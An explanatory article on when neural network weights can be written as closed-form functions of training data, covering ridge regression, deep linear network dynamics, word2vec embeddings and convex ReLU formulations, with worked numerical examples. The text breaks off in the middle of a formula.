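# Neural network weights as closed-form functions of training data: what such formulas explain and where they stop

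## What does it mean to write a network's weights as a formula?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the function's outputs roughly match a collection of examples, called the training data. Developers can print out all the billions of weights in a large language model, but the list does not explain why a particular weight has the value it has.

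A closed-form expression for a network's weights is a formula that gives them in a finite number of standard operations on the training data and training settings. Such a formula would be the most direct explanation of the weights. For ridge regression, an old statistical model, one exists and fits on one line. For neural networks, researchers have found formulas that hold only in special cases, only approximately, or with other limitations, and much of the subject consists of working out how serious those limitations are.

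### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and one more adjustable number (the bias), and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias turns the inputs (3, 1) into 6 − 1 = 5, and the inputs (1, 3) into 0 because 2 − 3 is negative.

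A layer is a set of neurons with the same inputs. Its weight matrix W is a table with one neuron's weights in each row. The layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs and b is the list of biases. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the layers before the final one are called hidden. The running example in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) is a small network with three inputs, hidden layers of five and four neurons, and three outputs, which gives it 47 weights and 12 biases.

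The training loss measures the network's error on the training examples. A common choice is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer (the label), summed over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated steps. Each step computes the gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight, that shows how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and then moves every weight slightly downhill. Many developers add weight decay to the loss, a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights times a setting λ. A larger λ favors small weights over a close fit to the examples.

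The loss and the penalty together make up the training objective. Its global optimum is the set of weights at which the objective has its lowest possible value. A stationary point is any set of weights at which all the objective's slopes are zero. The objective can be much higher there than at the global optimum, just as a ball can come to rest in a dip halfway up a mountain.

### Ridge regression, where the formula works

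Ridge regression amounts to a single neuron with no bias and no activation function, trained with squared loss and weight decay. Its output is w·x, each input times its weight, summed. Take two training examples, the point (1, 0) with label 1 and the point (1, 1) with label 2, and set λ = 1. The training objective is

(1 − w₁)² + (2 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂².

The graph of this expression is a bowl, and both slopes are zero only at its lowest point. Setting them to zero gives 3w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, so w = (0.8, 0.6). Without weight decay, w would be (1, 1), which fits both labels exactly. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, and the predictions drop to 0.8 and 1.4.

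The same steps work for any number of examples and inputs. With the examples as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a list y, the weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, which is the counterpart of dividing by a number. In the example, XᵀX + λI has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and Xᵀy is (3, 2). These are the numbers in the two equations above.

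There is another way to write the same weights, and it matters more for what follows. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1998), in *Ridge Regression Learning Algorithm in Dual Variables*, derive it from the fact that, at the bottom of the bowl, the weights are a sum of the training examples themselves:

w = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with α = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

Each coefficient αᵢ is the residual of example i (its label minus its prediction) divided by λ. The entries of XXᵀ are dot products between pairs of examples, a rough measure of how similar they are. For the two points, XXᵀ + λI has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), which gives α = (0.2, 0.6). With these coefficients, 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 1) = (0.8, 0.6), as before.

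Statisticians call this the dual form, and it shows how much each example contributed to the weights. The point (1, 1) supplies all of the second weight and three quarters of the first. An example that the model fits perfectly has a coefficient of zero. The coefficients depend on one another, so they do not directly give the effect of removing an example. Deleting (1, 1) from the data raises the coefficient of (1, 0) from 0.2 to 0.5.

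The dual form also needs a matrix with one row per example, whereas the original form needs one row per weight. Saunders and colleagues tested the dual form on Boston house prices with 401 training examples. One of their models, a polynomial of degree five, had 371,293 parameters by their count, but the dual form required inverting only a 401-by-401 matrix.

### Why layers and nonlinearity break the formula

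With a second layer, the data cannot determine the individual weights, even without an activation function. Two linear layers compute W₂W₁x, so the data can at best determine the product W₂W₁. That product can be factored in infinitely many ways, much as 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 6. For any invertible matrix Q, the weights W₂Q⁻¹ and QW₁ give the same outputs as W₂ and W₁. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) choose an optimal pair of layers for which the hidden responses to the training items, plotted as points, form an elephant, a shape unrelated to the task.

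The optimal pairs with the smallest total squared weights are given by the formulas W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ. The matrices U, S and V come from the data and split the best single-layer answer into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, but R can be any rotation or reflection. So even with this restriction, the data do not fix the individual weights, though they do fix how similar the hidden responses to any two examples are.

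Now add a nonlinearity. Put one ReLU neuron with weights w in front of an output weight v, so that the output is v·max(0, w·x), and train it with weight decay on the same two points. The neuron may be on or off for each point, which makes four patterns, each with its own equations, and every further example can double the number. Suppose that v is positive and the neuron is on for both points. Then the product u = vw, which does the job that w did in ridge regression, satisfies

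u = (XᵀX + (λ/‖u‖)I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. This is the ridge formula with one change, and the change spoils it, because the unknown u now stands on both sides. The values u = (0.8, 0.6) happen to solve it at λ = 1, since their length is exactly 1. For another λ one would typically guess a length, compute u, and adjust the guess until the two agree. In deeper networks the tangle is worse. Alasmary writes out the equations for the sigmoid, an older, S-shaped activation function: the weights sit inside exponentials nested in other exponentials, and no rearrangement brings them to one side.

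Solving the zero-slope equations would not determine the weights either, because the equations have many solutions. Some solutions give the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so every solution of Alasmary's toy network comes in up to 2,880 arrangements. ReLU networks can also be rescaled, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains. For example, tripling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and dividing its outgoing weights by three gives the same function. Other solutions have a higher training loss. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that even the slightest nonlinearity usually gives a network with one hidden layer local minima that are not global optima. Finding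 a point with zero slope is enough in ridge regression, but for a network one must still check whether that point is a global minimum.

No formula that uses only arithmetic and roots can give exact-fit weights for every training set that has an exact fit. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) considers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. It shows that for any algebraic number, meaning any root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, some training set with rational entries has an exact fit, but only with weights from a number system that contains that number. The ridge formula adds, multiplies and divides, so with rational data and a rational λ it can only produce rational weights, which cannot fit such a training set when the chosen number is irrational. Allowing square roots, cube roots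 and so on still would not cover every case, because some algebraic numbers, such as the real solution of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, cannot be written using arithmetic and roots.

This is a worst-case result about specially constructed data, exact fits and training without weight decay. The construction doesn't apply to a network with more hidden neurons than examples, because such a network can fit any consistent data set exactly. Bertschinger and colleagues also note that rounded weights may be good enough in practice. The theorem rules out a universal formula, but formulas could still exist for particular data, particular architectures or limited precision.

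### Formulas for weights and formulas for functions

A formula for a network's weights differs from a formula for the function the network computes, although papers call both "closed form". In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short equation that reproduces given inputs and outputs, to the part of the network that plays the role of a force, and found Newton's law of gravitation. That equation describes what this part computes but gives none of its weights, and another network with quite different weights could lead to the same equation. Similarly, a ReLU network reduces to a single linear expression once it is known which neurons are on and which are off. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation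 for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) computes that expression from the trained weights for each region of inputs with a common on/off pattern. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) rewrites a language model's output as a linear map with a relative error of about one in a million, but each input text needs its own map. All three methods start from a trained network and describe its behavior, whereas a weight formula starts from the training data and produces the network.

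### Four questions for any weight formula

The weight formulas that researchers have proposed vary widely in strength. A formula may be exact or approximate, and it may describe the global optimum, a stationary point or one stage of training. It may give the weights explicitly or only state a self-consistency condition that they satisfy. It may also be too long to read.

Whether a formula is exact depends on what it is supposed to describe. In the two-point ridge problem, one step of gradient descent from zero weights, with a step size of 0.1, gives weights of exactly 0.2·Xᵀy, or (0.6, 0.4). Two more steps bring them to (0.76, 0.52) and then (0.80, 0.56), close to the final (0.8, 0.6). So 0.2·Xᵀy is an exact formula for the weights after one step but a mediocre approximation to the final weights. Similarly, a formula derived for an idealized network may be exact for infinitely small training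 steps but only roughly right for the steps used in practice.

The stage also matters because some derivations concern the global optimum. *From Complexity to Clarity* (Pilanci, 2024), for example, builds the best weights of a ReLU network from a geometric operation on training examples called the wedge product. Ordinary training need not reach the global optimum, given the bad local minima that Yun and colleagues found, so a theorem about the best weights can be correct and still not match a network trained in practice. Formulas for stationary points apply to more of the networks that training produces, but they don't single out any one of them.

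An explicit formula, such as the ridge formula, has only data and training settings on its right-hand side. In a self-consistency condition, such as the equation for u above, the right-hand side also depends on the trained network. Anyone with a finished network can test whether such a condition holds, and it may reveal structure in the weights, but nobody can evaluate it from the data alone. It is easy to mistake for an explicit formula when one of its coefficients depends on the network. For example, the statement that each αᵢ equals a residual divided by λ is a self-consistency condition, because the residuals depend on w. In ridge regression one can solve for the residuals and recover an explicit formula, but this is usually not possible in a network.

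Readability is the least precise of the four, but perhaps matters most to anyone who hopes to understand a model. An exact formula can be too long to read. *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, counts the flat pieces in the graph of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. With three inputs and four hidden neurons there are up to 15, and by the same rule 100 hidden neurons give up to 166,751. A complete list of those pieces would be exact, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network. A short weight formula can have a similar problem if it sums over billions of training examples.

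Mechanistic interpretability is the main existing attempt to make networks readable. It reverse-engineers a trained network into features (properties of the input that the network represents internally) and circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a computation). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Mechanistic interpretability generally takes the finished weights as given, so a readable formula for the weights would add an explanation of where those features and circuits came from.

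## When can training be solved exactly from start to finish?

A network's zero-slope equations usually have many solutions, but training leads to just one of them. Training starts from particular weights and changes them by a fixed rule, so a formula for the whole path would also give the final weights. Researchers have found such formulas for a few kinds of network. The simplest is the deep linear network, and the most realistic is a slightly altered version of word2vec, a 2013 method that turns words into lists of numbers.

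The derivations replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the step size goes to zero. This differential equation gives each weight's rate of change as a function of the current weights. Solving training exactly means finding a formula for the weights at any time t that depends only on t, the data and the starting weights.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network, such as the two-layer W₂W₁x from the introduction, has no activation function. The second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it changes training because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights.

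The smallest example has one weight in each layer, a and b, and the data require their product to be some number λₖ. (The subscript sets these numbers apart from the weight-decay setting λ. There is no weight decay here.) With squared loss, gradient flow gives

da/dt = ½b(λₖ − ab) and db/dt = ½a(λₖ − ab),

where the factor ½ is a learning rate that only sets the unit of time. The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight. When both are close to zero, neither moves much, however large the error is. As they grow they speed each other up, until ab comes close to λₖ and the error dies out.

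If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Call their common value sₖ, so that the product is sₖ². It obeys the equation d(sₖ²)/dt = sₖ²(λₖ − sₖ²), which biologists use for a population that grows until it runs out of room. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

sₖ²(t) = λₖ / (1 + (λₖ/sₖ²(0) − 1)e^(−λₖt)).

For a small start, the curve reaches half its final height at almost exactly

τₖ = (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/sₖ²(0)).

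Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a network with full weight matrices can behave like many of these two-weight networks side by side. They start from the matrix C = Σ yxᵀ, summed over the training examples, whose entries measure how strongly each output goes with each input. A singular value decomposition splits C into a sum of modes λₖuₖvₖᵀ, where each mode pairs an input pattern vₖ with an output pattern uₖ and has strength λₖ.

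The modes stay separate under two conditions. The inputs must be whitened, meaning that Σ xxᵀ is the identity matrix, so that no two inputs are correlated and all have the same overall size. (In the ridge formula without weight decay, whitening makes the inverse disappear and leaves only the product of inputs and labels, which here is C.) The starting weights must also be aligned with the data, in the form

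W₁ = R diag(sₖ)Vᵀ and W₂ = U diag(sₖ)Rᵀ.

The columns of V and U are the input and output patterns, R is any rotation, and diag(sₖ) has the numbers s₁, s₂ and so on along its diagonal. The remaining error is then C − W₂W₁ = U diag(λₖ − sₖ²)Vᵀ, and the first layer moves according to

dW₁/dt = ½W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) = R diag(½sₖ(λₖ − sₖ²))Vᵀ.

R and V are unchanged on the right-hand side. Only the sₖ change, and each follows its own copy of the two-weight equation.

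For a worked example, take the input (1, 0) with label (1.25, 0.75) and the input (0, 1) with label (0.75, 1.25). The inputs are already whitened. C has the rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), and its modes are the pattern (1, 1), with strength 2, and the pattern (1, −1), with strength 0.5. The first is what the two labels have in common and the second is how they differ. Let both modes start at sₖ²(0) = 0.0001. The learning times are

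½ × ln(20,000) ≈ 5 and 2 × ln(5,000) ≈ 17.

At time 2.5, halfway to its learning time, the strong mode has less than 1% of its final strength. By time 10, the strong mode, which captures what the examples share, is fully learned, but the weak mode, which captures how they differ, has barely begun to grow. The network therefore outputs roughly (1, 1) for either input. By time 25, it outputs (1.245, 0.755) for the first input and (0.755, 1.245) for the second, close to the correct labels.

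The logarithm varies slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the mode. The starting size matters less, but it affects how cleanly the modes separate. Making it 100 times smaller delays the strong mode by 2.3 time units and the weak one by 9.2.

At the end of training, sₖ² equals λₖ, and the weights become R√S Vᵀ and U√S Rᵀ, where S holds the strengths. These are the smallest optimal pairs of layers from the introduction. The starting weights determine the rotation R, which the data alone did not. An aligned start therefore gives an explicit formula for every weight at every moment, if the starting weights count as training settings. If the two layers start at different sizes, a² − b² stays constant during training, and a longer formula applies.

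Saxe and colleagues compared the S-shaped curves with simulated networks that learned 1,000 features of 32 items. They generated the features from a branching tree, so that related items shared many of them. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights. It was also reasonable for networks with the activation function tanh, though the researchers warn that this probably depends on the task. Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero, so a network with small starting weights is almost linear at first, and the formula should become less reliable once the weights have grown.

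More layers make the plateau longer and the rise steeper. With L weight matrices of equal starting strength, the product u of the weights along a mode grows at a rate proportional to L·u^(2−2/L)(λₖ − u). The power of u is 1 for two layers and approaches 2 as layers are added, so a small u grows far more slowly in a deep network. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, using an aligned start and the best learning rate for each depth. The number of steps needed for training leveled off as depth increased, as their theory predicts.

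### Starting from random weights

Developers normally start training from random weights, which are not aligned with the data. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) follow training from such a start. They keep the whitened inputs, set the second layer to zero and start the first layer with random perpendicular vectors of the same small length. Fukumizu gave a closed-form solution for this kind of start in 1998. Martin and colleagues combine it with random matrix theory, which predicts the average behavior of very large random tables of numbers.

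When the starting size ρ is small, training has two phases. In the first, called silent alignment because the loss does not visibly change, the directions in the network turn toward those of C while the outputs stay near zero. This takes about the same time however small ρ is. In the second phase, the strengths grow, largest first, on a timescale proportional to ln(1/ρ). At time c·ln(1/ρ) the network has learned every mode stronger than 1/(2c), up to the number allowed by the width of its hidden layer. The mode of strength 2 in the example would appear at c = 0.25 and the mode of strength 0.5 at c = 1. In simulations with 500 inputs, the measured curves for alignment and loss approached the predicted ones as ρ decreased.

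This makes the aligned start less restrictive than it looks, as long as the starting weights are small. Another exact theory, the neural tangent kernel, covers extremely wide layers or large starting weights, but in that regime the network's features hardly change during training.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to gain intuition about systems they cannot solve. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how closely any solvable network resembles one that people have used, something we can check for word2vec.

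### Word2vec and its target

Word2vec gives each word in a vocabulary an embedding, a list of perhaps 200 numbers. Training picks out pairs of words that occur near each other in a large text. For each pair, it lowers log(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the dot product of the two embeddings, which pushes x up. It also draws pairs of words at random and lowers log(1 + e^x) for them, which pushes x down. Words that occur near the same words end up with similar embeddings. The embeddings can complete analogies by arithmetic, even though nobody programs in any meanings. For example, king − man + woman lands near queen.

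Word2vec trains a two-layer linear network. The first layer looks up a word's embedding, and the second takes that embedding's dot products with the embeddings of other words. But the loss is not quadratic, so the solution for deep linear networks does not apply directly.

Part of the answer has been known since 2014, when Levy and Goldberg worked out what the dot products would be if the embeddings could be as long as necessary. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, take this result as their starting point. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Apart from adjustments for training settings, the best dot product is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

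PMIᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)).

If two words occur together three times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 3, about 1.10. The PMI is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance.

Real embeddings have too few dimensions to reach this optimum. With 10,000 words, the PMI matrix has 100 million entries, and 200 numbers per word cannot reproduce them all. Word2vec can therefore only approximate the matrix, and the 2014 result does not determine which approximation it finds. The approximation with the smallest total squared error makes poor embeddings, because a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on pairs of words that never occur together, whose PMI is minus infinity.

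### An explicit formula for word embeddings

Karkada and colleagues approximate the loss instead of approximating its optimum. They use a single table of embeddings for both words in a pair, where word2vec trains two. They then replace each logarithm with the first terms of its Taylor series around zero:

log(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ 0.693 − x/2 + x²/8.

The approximation is accurate only for small dot products. At x = 1 it gives 0.318 and the true value is 0.313, but at x = 4 it gives 0.69 and the true value is 0.018. The new loss is quadratic in x and therefore fourth-degree in the weights.

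For one pair of words, let A be the total weight that training gives to their real co-occurrences and B the weight that it gives to the same pair drawn at random. Up to a constant and an overall factor, their loss is

A(x²/4 − x) + B(x²/4 + x) = ¼(A + B)(x² − 2mx), with m = (A − B)/(½(A + B)).

Completing the square turns this into ¼(A + B)(x − m)² plus a constant. Each pair of words therefore has a target value m for its dot product. The table of all these targets is the matrix M*. If training weights real and random pairs equally, its entries are

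M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Two words that occur together three times as often as expected by chance get a target of 1, close to their PMI of 1.10. Words that never occur together get a target of −2, whereas their PMI is minus infinity. All entries lie between −2 and 2, so no pair can dominate a least-squares fit.

Now suppose that A + B is the same for every pair. The total loss is then a constant times the sum of squared differences between WWᵀ and M*, where the rows of W are the embeddings. This is a matrix factorization problem with a known answer, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. The best embeddings with d numbers each are

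W = V_d√Λ_d Q,

where the columns of V_d are the d leading eigenvectors of M*, the diagonal matrix Λ_d holds their eigenvalues λₖ, and Q is any rotation. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.) The formula requires the d leading eigenvalues to be nonnegative. In the authors' data 4,795 of 10,000 were, far more than the 200 they needed.

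If the matrix C from the earlier example stands in for M*, both words get the embedding 1 when each embedding has one number. With two numbers per word, the embeddings are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The dot products are then 1.25 for each word with itself and 0.75 between the two words, which match the entries of C exactly.

This formula is explicit because its right-hand side contains only word counts and training settings. The solution also covers the path to the global optimum. Under gradient flow from an aligned start, each direction grows along the same S-shaped curve as before, with the learning time τₖ and the eigenvalues of M* as the strengths. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as choosing shorter embeddings. Karkada and colleagues extend these growth curves to small random starts through silent alignment, but their derivation drops some small terms and leaves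 a fully rigorous bound on them to future work.

The formula also implies that two texts with the same pair counts would produce the same embeddings, however much their word order or grammar differed.

### What the reweighting condition excludes

The strongest restriction is that A + B must be equal for all pairs. Without it, common pairs such as "of the" have much more weight than rare ones. Karkada and colleagues meet the condition by dividing each pair's weight by Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ. Word2vec's standard settings partly reduce the imbalance by randomly skipping very frequent words.

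With equal weights, the squared error splits into separate contributions from the eigenvectors, so keeping the largest and discarding the rest minimizes the error. Unequal weights mix these contributions, and finding the best embeddings becomes weighted matrix factorization, which Gillis and Glineur proved to be NP-hard in 2011. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A modified eigenvector formula still holds in one special case, when the weight of each pair is the product of two numbers, one for each word.

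Like the result on exact fits in the introduction, this result concerns the worst case. The weights that word2vec uses on real text could still be easy to handle, or close to weights that are. Experiments would have to test whether they are close enough to the solvable case.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their altered version on two billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per embedding. They also computed embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M*, without training. The table gives the share of analogies each method completed correctly, and the rank correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human ratings for two collections of word pairs (MEN and WordSim353).

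| Embeddings | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Altered version, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Computed from M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Computed from PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Computed from PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The formula comes within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies and within 0.02 on the other tests. The formula and PMI without negative entries score about the same on similarity ratings but differ on analogies. The vocabulary covered only 53% of the analogy pairs in the benchmark, so the scores apply to common words. Computing M* and its eigenvectors took about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card, whereas training the benchmark models took 12 hours.

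Word2vec and the altered version also learned similar directions, which their similar scores alone would not guarantee. In both, the words nearest to the first direction were personal names such as Jones, Scott and Michael, which are typical of biographies. Those nearest to the second concerned government (council, national, republic), and those nearest to the third concerned geography (adjacent, located, bay). Later directions also matched, apart from small changes in order. For example, the 11th direction of word2vec and the 10th of the altered version both concerned warfare.

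By the hundredth direction, the nearest words in both models seemed unrelated ("il northern di worker laid" in word2vec). The formula is as exact for that direction as for the first, but the direction doesn't match any concept a person would recognize.

In further runs on a smaller collection of news and other texts, Karkada and colleagues made the two main changes one at a time. The quartic loss hardly affected how the directions grew, except that it kept the weights from drifting upward late in training. Equal weighting, the restriction that makes the exact solution possible, was the main source of the remaining mismatch. It made the directions grow cleanly one after another, whereas in ordinary word2vec they mix a little.

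### Why analogies become arithmetic

The formula turns the question of why king − man + woman lands near queen into one about M*, and hence about word counts. Karkada and colleagues found that difference vectors such as man − woman depend mostly on a few leading eigenvectors. As they included more eigenvectors, the component these differences shared first became clearer and then began to disappear in noise.

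*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of linear analogies from a simple model of language, in which a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, each written as +1 or −1. With the attributes royal and male, king is (+1, +1), queen is (+1, −1), man is (−1, +1) and woman is (−1, −1). Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the symmetric version, agreement on attribute k multiplies the chance that two words occur together by 1 + rₖ, and disagreement multiplies it by 1 − rₖ.

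The logarithm in PMI turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Apart from a constant, each term is a number γₖ times the product of the two words' values for that attribute. The eigenvectors of the PMI matrix are therefore the attributes themselves, and the embedding of a word is its list of attributes with the kth entry multiplied by √γₖ. King − man + woman gives (√γ₁, −√γ₂), exactly the embedding of queen.

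Without the logarithm, the ratio Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) stays a product, and multiplying it out creates extra eigenvectors for combinations of attributes. One is royal times male, where king and woman have the value +1 and queen and man have the value −1. In that direction, king − man + woman equals 3, but queen is at −1. An embedding with enough dimensions to include many such directions gets the analogy wrong. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings from the logarithm completed more analogies than those from the raw ratio. M* has no logarithm, but when its entries are small it differs from PMI only by a small cubic correction, so it should have most of the logarithm's advantage.

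The model also explains why analogies still work after researchers delete from the data every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as king with queen and man with woman. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and 65,536 table entries, of which only 256 are for pairs that differ in gender alone. The information about gender is spread over all the other entries, in how each word occurs with the rest of the vocabulary. Deleting such pairs from the Wikipedia counts also reduced accuracy very little.

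Real words are messier than this. "Bank" has several unrelated meanings, and some attributes apply only when another does, as a dog breed applies only to dogs. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they found that analogies persisted in the model after they added noise and removed 85% of the words. This suggests the explanation can hold without a complete and tidy vocabulary.

### Toward language models and ReLU networks

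Modern language models predict the next word from a whole passage, not from one other word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, find the same order of learning in a simplified version of that task. Their matrix records which words ever follow which passages in the training text, and a mode of strength σₖ is learned in time proportional to 1/σₖ. In a small experiment, a two-layer transformer (the architecture used in current language models) could distinguish animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and learned finer distinctions, such as whether something lives in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

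The proof covers much less than the experiment. It uses squared loss, whereas language models use cross-entropy, and it lets training set each passage's embedding directly instead of having a transformer compute it. It also assumes embeddings at least as long as the vocabulary, but practical models have much shorter ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave the cross-entropy case open because that loss couples the modes.

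Another line of work follows a single concept through training. Researchers often search a language model for a direction that represents a concept, to detect the concept or steer the model. This works well only if the direction is the same in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study this consistency in a linear network that sees shapes in two colors. They take the average difference between red squares and red circles, do the same for the blue shapes, and measure the cosine of the angle between the two differences, α, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

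Two modes determine α. One separates squares from circles, and the other separates red squares and blue circles from the remaining two combinations. Let ν be the strength of the second mode divided by that of the first, with νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the labels. After unlimited training,

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y))/(1 + √(νₓν_y)).

For νₓ = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, α is 0.60 for the inputs alone, 0.92 for the labels, and 0.82 for the network at the end of training. With nine hidden layers instead of one, the network would end at 0.91, closer to the labels. In the usual case, where the shape mode is stronger overall, α overshoots its final value during training. With a very small initialization, α comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time, so a developer who stopped training then would see an almost perfect concept direction that further training would make worse.

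Yang and colleagues' results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the output layer is always at its best setting for the current hidden layer, and that the data are symmetric across the values of each concept. Their solution for the path is also implicit. It gives the time at which a mode reaches a given strength, so finding the strength at a given time requires solving the equation numerically.

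The theory extends to infinitely wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, where two common kinds of activation function, including ReLU, provably never increase the agreement between concept directions and usually reduce it. A test of this on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, removed the activation function from one layer just before measuring. Agreement rose for all 18 concepts tested, each a pair of languages such as English and Spanish. Classifiers trained on the resulting directions improved by about one percentage point on average. The test confirms the sign of the effect in a real model, but the formula for α did not predict its size.

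*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) analyzes ReLU networks of ordinary width by replacing each ReLU with a gate, a switch that is on for some training examples and off for others. If the gates stay fixed during training, each route through the network is a deep linear network with its own subset of the data, and the solution by modes still applies. That solution still requires the weights to be aligned with the data and the input correlations to share the same modes.

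The first test by Jarvis and colleagues has four data points. The label depends on whether the first two inputs agree, a pattern called XOR that no linear rule on those two inputs can capture. A third input separates the two labels by a gap of 2Δ, so a linear rule works whenever Δ is above zero. They solved the training of two gated networks, one with a route for each label and one with a route for each point. They then trained ordinary ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons, and their loss closely followed that of whichever gated network learned faster. The two gated networks learn equally fast at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value, the ReLU network learns a nonlinear rule even when a linear one would work.

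The calculation predicts the course of training only because suitable gates can be guessed from the layout of four points. For any ReLU network, one can record which neurons are on and use that record to build a gated network that matches it exactly. But those gates come from the trained network, so the result is a self-consistency condition rather than an explicit formula.

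## Can the best weights of a ReLU network be built from a few training points?

The solutions above follow training from start to finish, but for ReLU networks they require knowing in advance which neurons will be on for which examples. Another approach looks only for the global optimum. Pilanci, whose wedge-product result the introduction mentioned, proved that the best two-layer ReLU network can consist of neurons that each depend on a small set of training points. His formula is exact for one kind of weight penalty and approximate for ordinary weight decay.

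### Weight decay as a Lasso penalty

In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each hidden neuron adds v·max(0, w·x + b) to the output, and weight decay penalizes it by λ(‖w‖² + v²). The penalty excludes biases. The rescaling from the introduction keeps the output the same but can lower this penalty. For example, a neuron with an input weight of 4 and an output weight of 1 has a penalty of 17λ, but rescaling both weights to 2 reduces it to 8λ. The penalty is lowest when ‖w‖ = |v|, where it equals 2λ‖w‖|v|.

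It is therefore enough to consider neurons with ‖w‖ = 1 and to give each one a single coefficient z, at a cost of 2λ|z|. With squared loss, the training objective becomes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ zⱼφⱼ(xᵢ))² + 2λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|, where φⱼ(x) = max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

If the functions φⱼ were fixed, this would be the Lasso, a statistical method from 1996 that is the same as ridge regression except that it penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares. This makes many coefficients exactly zero. With a single example and a single feature equal to 1, ridge regression shrinks a label y to y/(1 + λ), which is zero only if y is zero. The Lasso subtracts λ from a positive label, or gives zero if the label is smaller than λ.

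In a network, however, the φⱼ are adjustable, so there are infinitely many candidate features. Pilanci's theorems reduce them to a finite list. The theorems allow any convex loss, not only the squared loss used here. But *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) points out that this approach relies on ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c. It does not readily extend to smooth functions such as tanh or GELU, a relative of ReLU that many language models use.

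### One input: the network bends only at training points

With one input, every candidate is a ramp, either max(0, x − t) or max(0, t − x), and the kink t can be anywhere on the line. Pilanci's first theorem says that kinks at the n training points are enough. Some optimal network has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ zⱼ max(0, x − xⱼ) + Σⱼ zⱼ₊ₙ max(0, xⱼ − x) + c,

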